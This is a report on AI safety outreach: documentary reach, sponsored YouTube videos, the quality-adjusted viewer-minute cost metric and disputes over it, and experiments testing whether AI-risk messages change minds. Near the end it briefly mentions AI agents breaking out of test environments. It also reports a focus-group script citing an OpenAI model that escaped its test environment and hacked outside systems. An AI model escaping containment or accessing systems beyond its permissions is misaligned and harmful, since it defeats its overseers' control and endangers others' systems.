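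The trailer reached far more people than the cinema release. It had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, although the studio may have paid for some of those views as advertising. The trailer may have mattered more than the film for a low-engagement audience.

Home viewing could change this. The film came out on video in April, then streamed on Peacock, and was on Netflix by 15 September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people can now conveniently watch it, but there seems to be no public figure for how many have done so.

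The Center for Humane Technology, whose three co-founders appear in the film, also tried to turn viewers into campaigners by asking them to share the film with five people and host a screening. Its web page *The AI Doc*, for people who have just watched the film, offers a discussion guide, a report recommending changes to laws and product designs, and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The number of sign-ups from that page would give some idea of the film's effect, but nobody appears to have published it, or any study of whether the film changed viewers' minds.

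People who appear in a documentary have little say in how the director uses their interviews. Emily Bender, a linguist who is sceptical of grand claims about AI, agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to help viewers make sense of the debate. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) calls the finished film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". Bender objects that it takes talk of extinction too seriously, but an AI safety researcher who gives an interview risks the opposite, that a film will make the danger look silly.

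### Why 80,000 Hours cut its paid marketing

80,000 Hours has more experience of paying for reach than most groups in the field, but in 2025 it decided to do much less of it. Sponsorship was once its largest source of growth. *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* credits one large deal with about 18,000 new subscribers. The charity aimed most of its social media advertisements at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities, the people it thought its careers advice helped most.

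Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube creators. The marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and the charity's newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. But an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. The charity cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into its own videos. It kept giving away books because the analysis gave no reason to stop.

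This is good evidence that a large audience does not guarantee good recruits, even when the advertiser chooses its audience carefully. It is much weaker evidence about public awareness, which the analysis was not designed to measure. 80,000 Hours also did not report in its review how many promising users the advertisements brought or what each one cost, so other groups cannot judge how close the decision was.

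A sponsor can count subscribers within days, but careers take much longer to change. Eighteen months after one early round of advertisements, 70 people who had first heard of 80,000 Hours through them said it had changed their career plans in some way. A group that judges a channel by career changes may spend a lot of money before finding out that the channel is not working.

80,000 Hours has therefore moved from other people's channels to its own, while ControlAI has done the reverse. Both may be right. ControlAI wants large numbers of people to hear a simple message, and can pay for a new audience each time. 80,000 Hours needs some people to keep coming back until they are ready to change jobs, so its own subscribers are worth more to it. 80,000 Hours was also lucky that AI in Context's first video did so well. By the time of the review, people had spent more than twice as many hours with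 the charity's material in 2025 as in the whole of 2024, mostly because of video. If the first video had got only as many views as its makers expected, cutting the advertisements might have looked like a mistake.

### What to settle before paying

A sponsor and a creator should agree at the start who has the last word on the script. When 80,000 Hours sponsored the British YouTuber Tom Scott, its negotiator discussed the call to action with him and approved the script and the finished video. But the negotiator encouraged creators to use their own tone and judgement, having found that more viewers respond that way. Huxiu reports a much more controlling offer, which the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder turned down. It would have paid her well to say that AI would destroy humanity, and it came with a finished script that specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look.

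Too little control by a sponsor can also cause problems. In the SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI*, Green read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk but left out the word "extinction", according to *Zebras all the way down*, a critical post on the personal website fromjason.xyz. Extinction is the main point of ControlAI's campaign. A sponsor can ask to check quotations and facts without writing the script, and most creators would probably welcome the help.

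A group that pays a creator to warn about AI should also ask how the creator uses AI in their own work, since viewers who lose trust in the presenter may also lose trust in the warning. Rogelberg (2026) reports that in August 2026 Green apologised for his use of AI after fans accused him of producing videos with it, and said he would make less content.

A channel with a large following may not reach the people a campaign needs. Creators can see the age and country of their viewers, and a sponsor should ask for those figures before agreeing a price. A campaign that wants letters to British MPs gains little from a channel whose audience is 90% American. The sponsor should also ask which other AI safety groups have sponsored the channel or its close competitors, because another video on the same few science channels may mostly reach people who saw the earlier ones.

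Sponsors should choose their measure of success before the video comes out, so the results can't influence the choice. If they want viewers to write letters or join a course, they can give each creator a separate link and count what people do after clicking it, though this misses anyone who looks the group up later. If they want to spread awareness, they need to know what the channel's viewers would have thought without the video. To estimate this, a group with money for five creators could find ten who are willing, randomly choose five to pay first, and ask all ten audiences the same questions before the other five begin.

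## Estimating the cost of attention

A funder choosing between a long video and months of short clips needs a common unit to compare them. Evaluators tend to count time rather than views, because a view can mean a few seconds of a clip or half an hour of a documentary. A *viewer-minute* is one person watching a video for one minute, and an *engagement hour* is one hour that one person spends with an organisation's material in any format.

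The most ambitious public estimate comes from Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They wanted to compare AI safety charities by how much good they do per dollar, as GiveWell does for global health charities. They started with YouTube because its figures are the easiest to get. They had a stake in the answer, since Abramovitch makes grants through Manifund, and Chen wrote in Manifund's edition of the article that AI safety videos were among the site's most popular projects.

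### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

Abramovitch and Chen's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

> QAVM = views × length in minutes × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Dividing QAVM by cost gives QAVM per dollar. The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes. Some creators sent their viewing data, and for the others Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video. To calculate cost, they counted the makers' time at its market rate, even if it was unpaid, and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors.

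The other three terms are judgements, and Abramovitch and Chen encourage readers to substitute their own.

| Factor | What it measures | What a score of 1 means | Usual range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audience quality | How much it matters to reach these people | A person chosen at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity | How well the message gets across, and how important it is | A minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
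| Alignment of message | How close the message is to what the evaluator wants people to hear | Exactly the evaluator's preferred message | −1 to 1 |

Audience quality can go far outside its usual range. Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about a call to pause AI, would give a video about a pause an alignment score of 0.5. Alignment can also be negative. For an evaluator who wants AI to slow down, a video in favour of speeding it up does more harm with every view.

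Suppose a 12-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and viewers watch a third of it on average. That makes 400,000 viewer-minutes, or 40 per dollar. An evaluator who scores the audience at 4, fidelity at 0.5 and alignment at 1 multiplies this by the product of the scores, 2, to get 80 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. Another evaluator who scores the audience at 8 and agrees on the other two scores gets 160.

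The definitions of fidelity and alignment overlap. Both include how much the evaluator cares about the message, so an evaluator can easily mark down an off-topic video twice.

### What a dollar bought in September 2025

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce around 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 adjusted hours. Species did particularly well, as did *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast that earns a lot from sponsors. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than long podcasts and short clips.

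Michael Dickens, who commented on the article, used the same data to calculate each channel's views per dollar. He also published a score that combines views with viewer-minutes. The viewer-minutes in the last column of the table are calculated backwards from his figures, before any adjustment for quality, so they are approximate.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
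| AI in Context | 36 | about 350 |
| Species | 35 | about 340 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | about 240 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | about 170 |
| AI Risk Network | 8 | about 140 |
| *The Inside View* (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | about 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | about 30 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | about 30 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | about 20 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | about 20 |

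Rational Animations is low on the list because it had spent almost $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

Abramovitch and Chen compared these results with three simpler ways to buy attention.

| Method | Price | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay people to watch | $6 an hour, roughly the world's average income | 10 |
| Promote a video on YouTube | $0.03 for a view of about 15 seconds | 8 |
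| Show a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl | $8 million for 120 million viewers | 7.5 |

They then tripled the Super Bowl figure, to about 24 QAVM per dollar, because its viewers are mostly American. Elsewhere Abramovitch suggested that an average American might count for about seven times the world average, in line with income. Multiplying by seven instead of three would raise the figure to more than 50.

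Comparing 150 to 300 QAVM with 8 or 10 plain viewer-minutes exaggerates the advantage of AI safety channels, because only their figure is adjusted for quality. Plain minutes make a fairer comparison. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a recruitment page from a San Francisco venue that works with Manifund, puts the return on AI safety videos at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That is still 12 to 16 times the return on the alternatives, and the figures for those alternatives leave out the cost of making something to show.

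But some minutes are more useful than others. One commenter thought advertisements would reach much less promising viewers, because those viewers had not chosen to watch. Chen agreed, but pointed out that advertisements may be better at reaching people who have never heard of AI risk.

Sponsoring a whole video about AI risk can buy much more attention per dollar than sponsoring a brief mention. According to one YouTube creator, a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a mention in a video with a million views. If the mention lasted one minute and every viewer watched it, the sponsor would get 14 to 33 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the entire video were about AI risk and people watched for nine minutes on average, the same fee would buy 130 to 300. Creators may charge more for this, but a sponsor could pay several times the usual fee and still get more viewing time per dollar.

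### AI in Context's eleven cents an hour

In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) uses a simpler measure, dollars per engagement hour. The video about *AI 2027* cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people had watched it for about 1.4 million hours by December 2025. That is $0.11 per hour, or 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with about 350 in September. The figure rose even though Messinger valued the team's time more highly than Abramovitch and Chen had, because the video's views had roughly doubled since September at almost no extra cost.

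The video about Grok cost about $174,000, and people watched it for 419,000 hours. That is $0.42 per hour, slightly more than the $0.39 Messinger reports, which would mean a total cost of $163,000. The difference may come from rounding or from a small change in how the team valued staff time, and it is too small to affect the comparison with the charity's other work.

The estimate depends on how much an hour of video is worth. Messinger's team thinks it could be worth between a third and one three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people the charity wants to reach, and watching takes less effort than reading, but more of the viewers would never have found the charity otherwise. The table shows what it cost to produce the equivalent of one hour of reading.

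| Value of a video hour, compared with a reading hour | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| 1/3 | $0.34 | $1.25 |
| 1/30 | $3.43 | $12.46 |
| 1/300 | $34 | $125 |

80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024 and counted 578,733 engagement hours, or $17.94 an hour. Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment on the 80,000 Hours review that this was up from $14.93 in 2022. At a value of 1/3 or even 1/30, both videos were cheaper than the 2024 average. At 1/300, the *AI 2027* video cost almost twice as much as the average and the Grok video seven times as much. The *AI 2027* video would match the average at about 1/157, and the Grok video at about 1/43.

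Messinger's team says that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the lower end for programmes the charity considers worthwhile. That may be true, because $17.94 is an average and one-to-one careers advice presumably costs far more per hour. The average is a crude standard, though, because it includes the cost of the advice service and job board but not the time people spend using them. It also includes about $3 million of marketing but excludes most of the engagement that came directly from paid marketing. Without that $3 million, the average falls to about $12.75. Almost two-thirds of the hours came from podcasts, so the average doesn't really measure the cost of an hour's reading.

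Each of these accounting problems changes the result by much less than the hundredfold range in the value of a video hour. A group in this position would learn more by finding out what viewers remember than by calculating its costs more precisely.

### How corrections changed the rankings

Trazzi objected to his score the day after the article came out. Abramovitch had asked him for viewer-minutes but received only view counts, and had used those to estimate the viewing time of his TikTok clips. Trazzi said the estimate was about ten times too low. He also thought his costs should be $8,000 rather than $24,000, for the four weeks he had worked on a grant. With both changes, his score rose from 18 to 389.

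Abramovitch accepted that the data could be wrong but rejected the lower cost. He argued that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and that the unpaid weeks should be counted at the $2,000 a week he was asking donors for. Otherwise, any creator could improve their score by working unpaid for a while. Using $26,000 and 4.15 million viewer-minutes, Trazzi calculated 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Trazzi first described the 18 and the 389 as QAVM per dollar, but later gave the same 18 as plain viewer-minutes, which fits the rest of the data, so the quality adjustment still has to be applied. Abramovitch and Chen had multiplied his clips' minutes by 0.1, because they thought people scroll through TikTok passively and that excerpts from other people's interviews don't convey a message well. Trazzi thought the multiplier should be about 1, because many of his viewers are older people in rich countries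 and most of the viewing time comes from clips longer than a minute. The corrected score is between 16 QAVM per dollar with a multiplier of 0.1, which is worse than a Super Bowl ad, and 160 with a multiplier of 1, which is as good as a successful YouTube channel.

Robert Miles's score is even less certain. Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and costs of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. With a quality multiplier of 12, that gives about 380 QAVM per dollar. Miles replied that his own channel had 46.4 million viewer-minutes and that his appearances on Computerphile added an estimated 97.3 million. He had also received only about $300,000 in grants. With all his corrections, the score is about 5,700.

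That is probably too high. The $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time when he was funding himself, and Computerphile presumably paid some of the cost of its videos. But even with the original $1 million, the extra minutes would raise his score to about 1,700, several times the score of a typical good channel.

The multiplier of 12 comes from an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, nearly all at Mox or a local social event, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Trazzi replied that people naturally remember Miles because he was the first person to make such videos and is one of the few who show their face.

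The survey is some evidence that Miles is good at recruiting researchers, but little evidence of his value to a campaign that needs voters. This matters because the multipliers affected the ranking more than the viewing data did. The multipliers differed by a factor of 120 between Miles and Trazzi's clips, while viewer-minutes per dollar differed by a factor of about 20 across the whole list.

Other assumptions affect particular kinds of channel:

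- **Podcasts.** Trazzi's most popular podcast episodes hold viewers for an average of 12% of their length. For an hour-long episode, that is about seven minutes, compared with 20 if people watch 33%. Channels that sent their own data, such as *Cognitive Revolution*, are not affected.
- **The Future of Life Institute.** Its 17 million views were for the whole channel, including about 12 million for three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast alone had about a million. If the $500,000 cost estimate covers only the podcast, as Trazzi suspected, the podcast got two views per dollar and not 35.
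- **Paid views.** Suppose a podcast buys views of an hour-long episode at $0.03 each, and people leave after 15 seconds. The real result is about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, but an evaluator who assumes they watched 33% will count 667.
- **Income.** Abramovitch and Chen put *Cognitive Revolution*'s costs at $750,000 and its income at $500,000, for a net cost of $250,000. Another $200,000 from sponsors would multiply its score by five, even if nobody watched for any longer. If income matched costs, the formula would divide by zero.

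Readership of newspaper articles is also hard to estimate. In the discussion, Otto Barten estimated that the Existential Risk Observatory's work gained 254 minutes of attention per dollar, assuming that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. He based the number of readers mostly on circulation, and acknowledged that this might overstate it. If only one in ten of those people read the article, the estimate falls to about 25 minutes per dollar.

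### Is the sixtieth minute worth as much as the first?

Adding up viewer-minutes implies that ten people watching for one minute are worth the same as one person watching for ten. Dickens thought this overrated long videos, because a person's hundredth minute probably matters far less than their first.

Whether he is right can change which format looks better. If 100 million people watch a two-minute clip to the end and four million finish an hour-long video, the long video has more viewer-minutes, 240 million against 200 million. But if the value of a view grows with the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, each minute adds less than the one before. A view of the clip is then worth ln 3, or about 1.1, and a view of the long video is worth ln 61, or about 4.1. Across all viewers, the clip's total value is almost seven times that of the long video.

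| How value grows with time | 100 million people for 2 minutes | 4 million people for 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to minutes | 200 million | 240 million |
| ln (1 + minutes) | 110 million | 16 million |
| ln (1 + hours) | 3.3 million | 2.8 million |

The last row uses the same formula but measures time in hours, so value stays nearly proportional to time for the first several minutes and levels off much later. The clip's value is still slightly higher, but the long video's would be higher with five million viewers.

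This is close to the view of Abramovitch, who was unsure at four million but would choose the long video at five or six million. That makes an hour worth at least 17 times as much as two minutes. If value were proportional to minutes, an hour would be worth 30 times as much, and under the logarithm in minutes it would be worth less than four times as much. Abramovitch and Dickens therefore both think that extra minutes lose value, but they differ on how soon.

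Abramovitch's main argument is that nobody acts because of a clip lasting a minute or less. He asked Dickens to compare such a clip with a ten-minute video, a 100-minute podcast and a 1,000-minute book. This is a good reason to doubt that value levels off after the first minute. But people who finish a book that long were probably more interested to begin with, so what they do next is not all due to the book. Perhaps the early minutes achieve little by themselves, the next few hours matter a great deal, and after that people mostly hear what they already know. A logarithm could not describe this, because it always gives the most value to the first minute.

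Another commenter thought almost nobody acts because of a single video, long or short. Like Trazzi, the commenter valued a clip as one exposure among several. The commenter would rather have 20 million views of 25 seconds on Trazzi's channel than 500,000 views of half an hour on *Cognitive Revolution*, even though the podcast would have almost twice as many viewer-minutes. The reason was that many of the podcast's listeners are already convinced.

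Advertising income offers a little evidence. One creator earned about $7 per thousand views from a 40-minute video and about $4 from a ten-minute one, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. But these figures depend on how many advertisements YouTube shows in each video.

Even if everyone agreed on a curve, they would still need to know how long each person watched, not just the average. Suppose everyone who clicks on a video watches for ten minutes. On the logarithmic curve, with time in minutes, each view is worth about 2.4. If three in ten watch for 33 minutes and the rest leave at once, the average is still about ten minutes, but each view is worth only about 1.1 on average. Creators also can't tell how often the same person watches several videos on the subject, perhaps on different channels.

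Dickens tried to avoid choosing a curve by taking the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar. AI in Context came first with 1.55, just ahead of Species, and Trazzi's clips came fifth with 0.85. These scores used the original estimate of Trazzi's viewing time, 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Raising it to 160 would roughly triple his score and put him first. Short clips can therefore come first or last among these ten channels, depending on the data and how much a minute of viewing is valued.

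### What the next dollar buys

These figures are averages, as Abramovitch acknowledges. A donor needs to know the marginal cost, which is the cost of the extra viewing a new donation would produce. After the *AI 2027* video, AI in Context's average cost was $0.11 per hour of viewing. The next $174,000 paid for the Grok video, at $0.42 per hour. A donor who expected the earlier price would have got just over a quarter of the viewing they expected. The Grok video was still very cheap per hour, but most channels could not count on a second video doing as well.

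The team had expected the *AI 2027* video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At the average viewing time the video later had, that would have produced between 2,400 and 7,900 hours of viewing at $20 to $68 each, which is more than 80,000 Hours was paying per hour for its work as a whole. Messinger warned in September that the channel's next video would probably do less well.

Abramovitch and Chen's list also leaves out channels that failed, so it is a poor guide to the cost of starting a new one. If one new channel in ten produces 140 viewer-minutes per dollar and the other nine attract no viewers, a funder who backs all ten equally gets 14 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is not much better than paying people to watch.

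Dickens suggested adjusting for luck by giving less weight to the results of channels with few videos. The host of *Doom Debates* wanted an adjustment in favor of young channels, which look expensive at first because they pay for growth years before the audience arrives. Abramovitch preferred to count only past results, since every creator could make a case for future growth. His rule measures past results fairly, but a donor is paying for future viewing and has to make some forecast.

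The estimate for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, depends heavily on whose costs are counted. The film had 507,000 views by September 2025. If people watched a third of it on average, that is about 4.6 million viewer-minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. Counting only the prize as the cost gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, about two-thirds of the figure for Species.

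The prize differs from what the film cost to make. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, Trazzi guessed that Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 and possibly less than $10,000. At $10,000, the film produced 456 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi noted elsewhere that this leaves out Shepherd's own time. If that time was worth $30,000, the total cost rises to $40,000 and the figure drops to 114. The institute paid a prize for a finished film, so entrants bore the cost of films that did not win. A funder who commissioned a similar film would take on the risk of paying for an unsuccessful one.

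Trazzi also argued that an original story like Shepherd's is worth more per minute than another video about *AI 2027*. People who follow AI safety on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels, and someone who has seen four versions of a scenario will learn little from the fifth. He proposed adding factors for originality and for filling a gap. Both are meant to estimate what one more video would add, and both would be as subjective as the existing three factors.

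### Attempts to improve the estimates

Abramovitch planned to extend the estimates to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare them with training programmes, research and lobbying. He and Chen added *Writing Doom* to their unadjusted figures, but they do not seem to have published a later edition of the full ranking. Trazzi proposed dropping viewing time from the formula and multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the action requested in the video.

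An economics student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test the quality scores on people watching the videos. The student proposed to hold eight watch parties with ten people each, record what the viewers understood and wanted to learn next, and pay three raters to score about 50 videos. Four experts would check the scoring rules. No results appear to be public.

Such a study could replace one person's opinion of fidelity with something closer to a measurement. It would be less useful for a low-engagement audience, because the participants would be people in Berkeley paid $40 an hour for a 90-minute session. Someone who would have swiped away after three seconds on TikTok will watch to the end if paid. Showing the videos in an ordinary feed, then questioning both the people who kept watching and those who didn't, would avoid this problem.

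One commenter compared QAVM to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, not the number of malaria cases it prevents. GiveWell can estimate how many lives the nets save because researchers have measured in trials how many deaths they prevent. To estimate anything a funder ultimately wants from viewer-minutes, someone would have to measure what the viewing changed.

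## Testing whether a message changes minds

A video about AI risk can get a million views without changing anyone's mind. The view count shows only how many people clicked or let the video play. Likes come mostly from people who enjoyed the video, and many of them may have already agreed with it. Someone who comments that the video terrified them may have felt that way for years before watching it. Few viewers react at all, as Michaël Trazzi found with his clips.

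A message persuades people if they end up believing something they would not have believed without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so researchers compare a group that received it with a group that did not.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether a two-minute video increases support for compulsory safety tests of powerful AI systems. It recruits 2,000 people and randomly picks 1,000 of them to watch the video. The other 1,000, the control group, watch a two-minute video about beekeeping. Everyone then answers the same questions. If 55% of those who saw the AI video support the tests, compared with 50% of the control group, the best estimate is that the video raised support by five percentage points.

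That conclusion depends on random assignment. If people had chosen their own video, those who picked the one about AI over the one about bees would probably have been more worried about AI to start with. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, politics and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If news of an AI scandal breaks on the morning of the test, it affects both groups.

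The question must also leave room for people's answers to change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation, asks people how much they agree that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Many will agree before they see any message. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) instead paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and made American voters choose between the two. Opponents will raise those objections, so a forced choice is also a more realistic measure of support.

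In AI Impacts' poll on arguments about AI risk, people's estimates depended partly on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. The group that sees a message and the group that doesn't therefore need identical answer forms.

A few weeks later, the researchers question both groups again without showing the video again. Most effects shrink, as they did in the chatbot experiments on British politics. Researchers also need to check who drops out, because if people who disliked the video don't return, it will look more persuasive than it was.

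Careful researchers publish their main question and method of analysis before they collect data, a step called preregistration. Without it, someone who measures 20 outcomes can expect one to look significant by luck, and can then present that one as the purpose of the study.

### Why before-and-after surveys flatter the message

Many tests of AI risk messages have no control group. Participants answer some questions, see the message and answer the same questions again. This is cheap, but researchers can't tell whether the message or something else changed the answers. People who have just read an article about AI and extinction can also guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

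*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an early study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory. It consisted of ten surveys, each testing one video or article on 50 American or Dutch adults. On average, 40% of people moved AI up their list of likely causes of human extinction or added it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

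The scoring made the messages look better than they were. The study counted a lowered estimate as "no effect". Vasco Grilo objected in a comment that this ignores people whom the message pushed the wrong way. The scoring also counts random increases as successes. In the AI Impacts poll, three people lowered their estimate for every four who raised it, but the Observatory's rule would have counted only those who raised it.

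The average rise of 6.8 points avoids that problem, but without a control group it is impossible to tell how much of the rise the message caused. Georgiadis did not follow up with participants either, and relied on earlier research to claim that about half of such effects last. Peter Wildeford also warned about Prolific, the website that supplied the participants. Its American users are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

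Asking people to judge their own change of mind is a worse test. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* did this in its pilot study of four short texts. The question offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", plus "no change". In the study, 79% of people reported more concern, but 60% would have done so if everyone had ticked an answer at random.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Each time, they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity permanently disempowered if companies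 went ahead largely unimpeded.

| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump by 20 points when only a few of them moved up.

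The fall among experts comes from two people. Newcomers moved most, plausibly because they had the most to learn, but the survey did not ask people how much they had heard about the subject until after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

The audience was also very different from the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only one had heard nothing about the subject. The event seems to have worked for people willing to spend an hour on AI risk on a Wednesday evening, but it provides little evidence of how a less engaged audience would respond.

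### Text against video

Georgiadis found that videos raised awareness more than articles did, by an average of 4.8%. But the three videos and seven articles also differed in wording, speakers and length. All three Dutch-language items were articles. The videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking.

The CNN segment seemed especially effective, and Geoffrey Miller suggested in a comment that Hawking's reputation might explain it. Jakub Kraus pointed out that most of the segment was an interview with the author James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective. Another commenter wondered whether longer items worked better. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from ten different items.

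A fairer test gives one group a video and another group the same words as text. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues did this with political messages in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). People were more likely to believe that something had really happened if they saw it on video, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or intentions.

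*Let's Get Reel*, a foreign policy experiment first released in July 2026, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video's effects were indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and slightly weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest changes in policy preferences. All three longer versions had stronger effects than the short text on everything except how closely people paid attention.

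This suggests that detail matters more than format once someone has agreed to pay attention. But texts don't always need to be long, since shorter replies worked about as well in the chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories. A group that cuts its 800-word article to two sentences should worry more about what it has removed than about whether to present the result as text or video.

Neither experiment was about AI risk, but the gap between text and video is probably small there too, because nothing about the subject obviously makes video more convincing. Video is better than text at making events believable, which may help with real incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments, although these happen inside computers and leave little to film. This advantage cannot help much with extinction, because it has not happened.

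Video can still achieve far more in total if more people choose to watch it. Suppose a feed offers a video and an article to 1,000 people each. If 40 watch the video, ten read the article, and both formats persuade one person in 20, the video persuades four times as many people. An experiment that pays everyone to finish would find no difference between them. For a low-engagement audience, whether people choose to watch may matter more than anything the experiments measure.

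### Everyday harms or extinction first

When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to choose between short messages, the themes of jobs and children did best, and the researchers think campaigns should start with them. Theme mattered more than style. All three messages about children did consistently well, but one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk do badly. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about things unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they say succeeded in mobilising the public. They think it worked because viewers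 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, so annihilation was not abstract to them.

People in this kind of test may also choose a message that doesn't change their minds. Someone who has worried about their job for years will pick the message about jobs, but it may tell them nothing new. A message about losing control of AI could be less appealing and still change more minds, because fewer people have heard the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and no before-and-after measure, so their results cannot show whether this happens. Their focus groups give another reason for caution about the jobs message, because participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

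*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, cites stronger evidence for starting with everyday harms. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab reported a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about randomly assigned AI harms. On an index of how willing each harm made people to act, the environment scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, so their ranking could not show its appeal.

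The index does not show how large the differences were. If it sets the top harm to 100, as the round number suggests, environmental messages might have raised willingness to act by 30 points and extinction messages by about four, or environmental messages by three points and extinction messages by less than half a point. The order would be the same, but in the second case a campaign would gain little by changing its subject.

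The ranking also depends on what researchers measure. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports Social Change Lab's finding that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The issue that makes AI seem most threatening may not be the one that makes people most willing to act.

The forum post's comparisons from outside the trial are less convincing. It compares about 300 people at a PauseAI protest in London with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes a minute, whereas the protesters gave up a day, and the residents were opposing something to be built near their homes. The post also says that Seismic Foundation found public concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also used Seismic's survey,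 describe that concern as steady, so the apparent fall may come from comparing different questions.

Making a risk feel personal may not be enough to win support for a policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026), from the University of Michigan, describes experiments in which people and an AI system wrote stories together about how their own lives would go under different policies on science funding and satellite cybersecurity. This made both risks feel much closer than writing about something unrelated did, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.80 is a large effect.) Support for policy rose by 0.67 standard deviations on satellites, but only by 0.10 on science funding, too little to distinguish from chance. A campaign that makes AI risk feel personal still has to check whether people support the policy it proposes.

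Focus groups by the research firm Engagious suggest a way to combine everyday harms and extinction in one message. In July and August 2026, the firm tested scripts on conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present harms such as job losses, data centres and harm to children, then describing a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The recommended script turns to catastrophe only after that and ends with specific laws.

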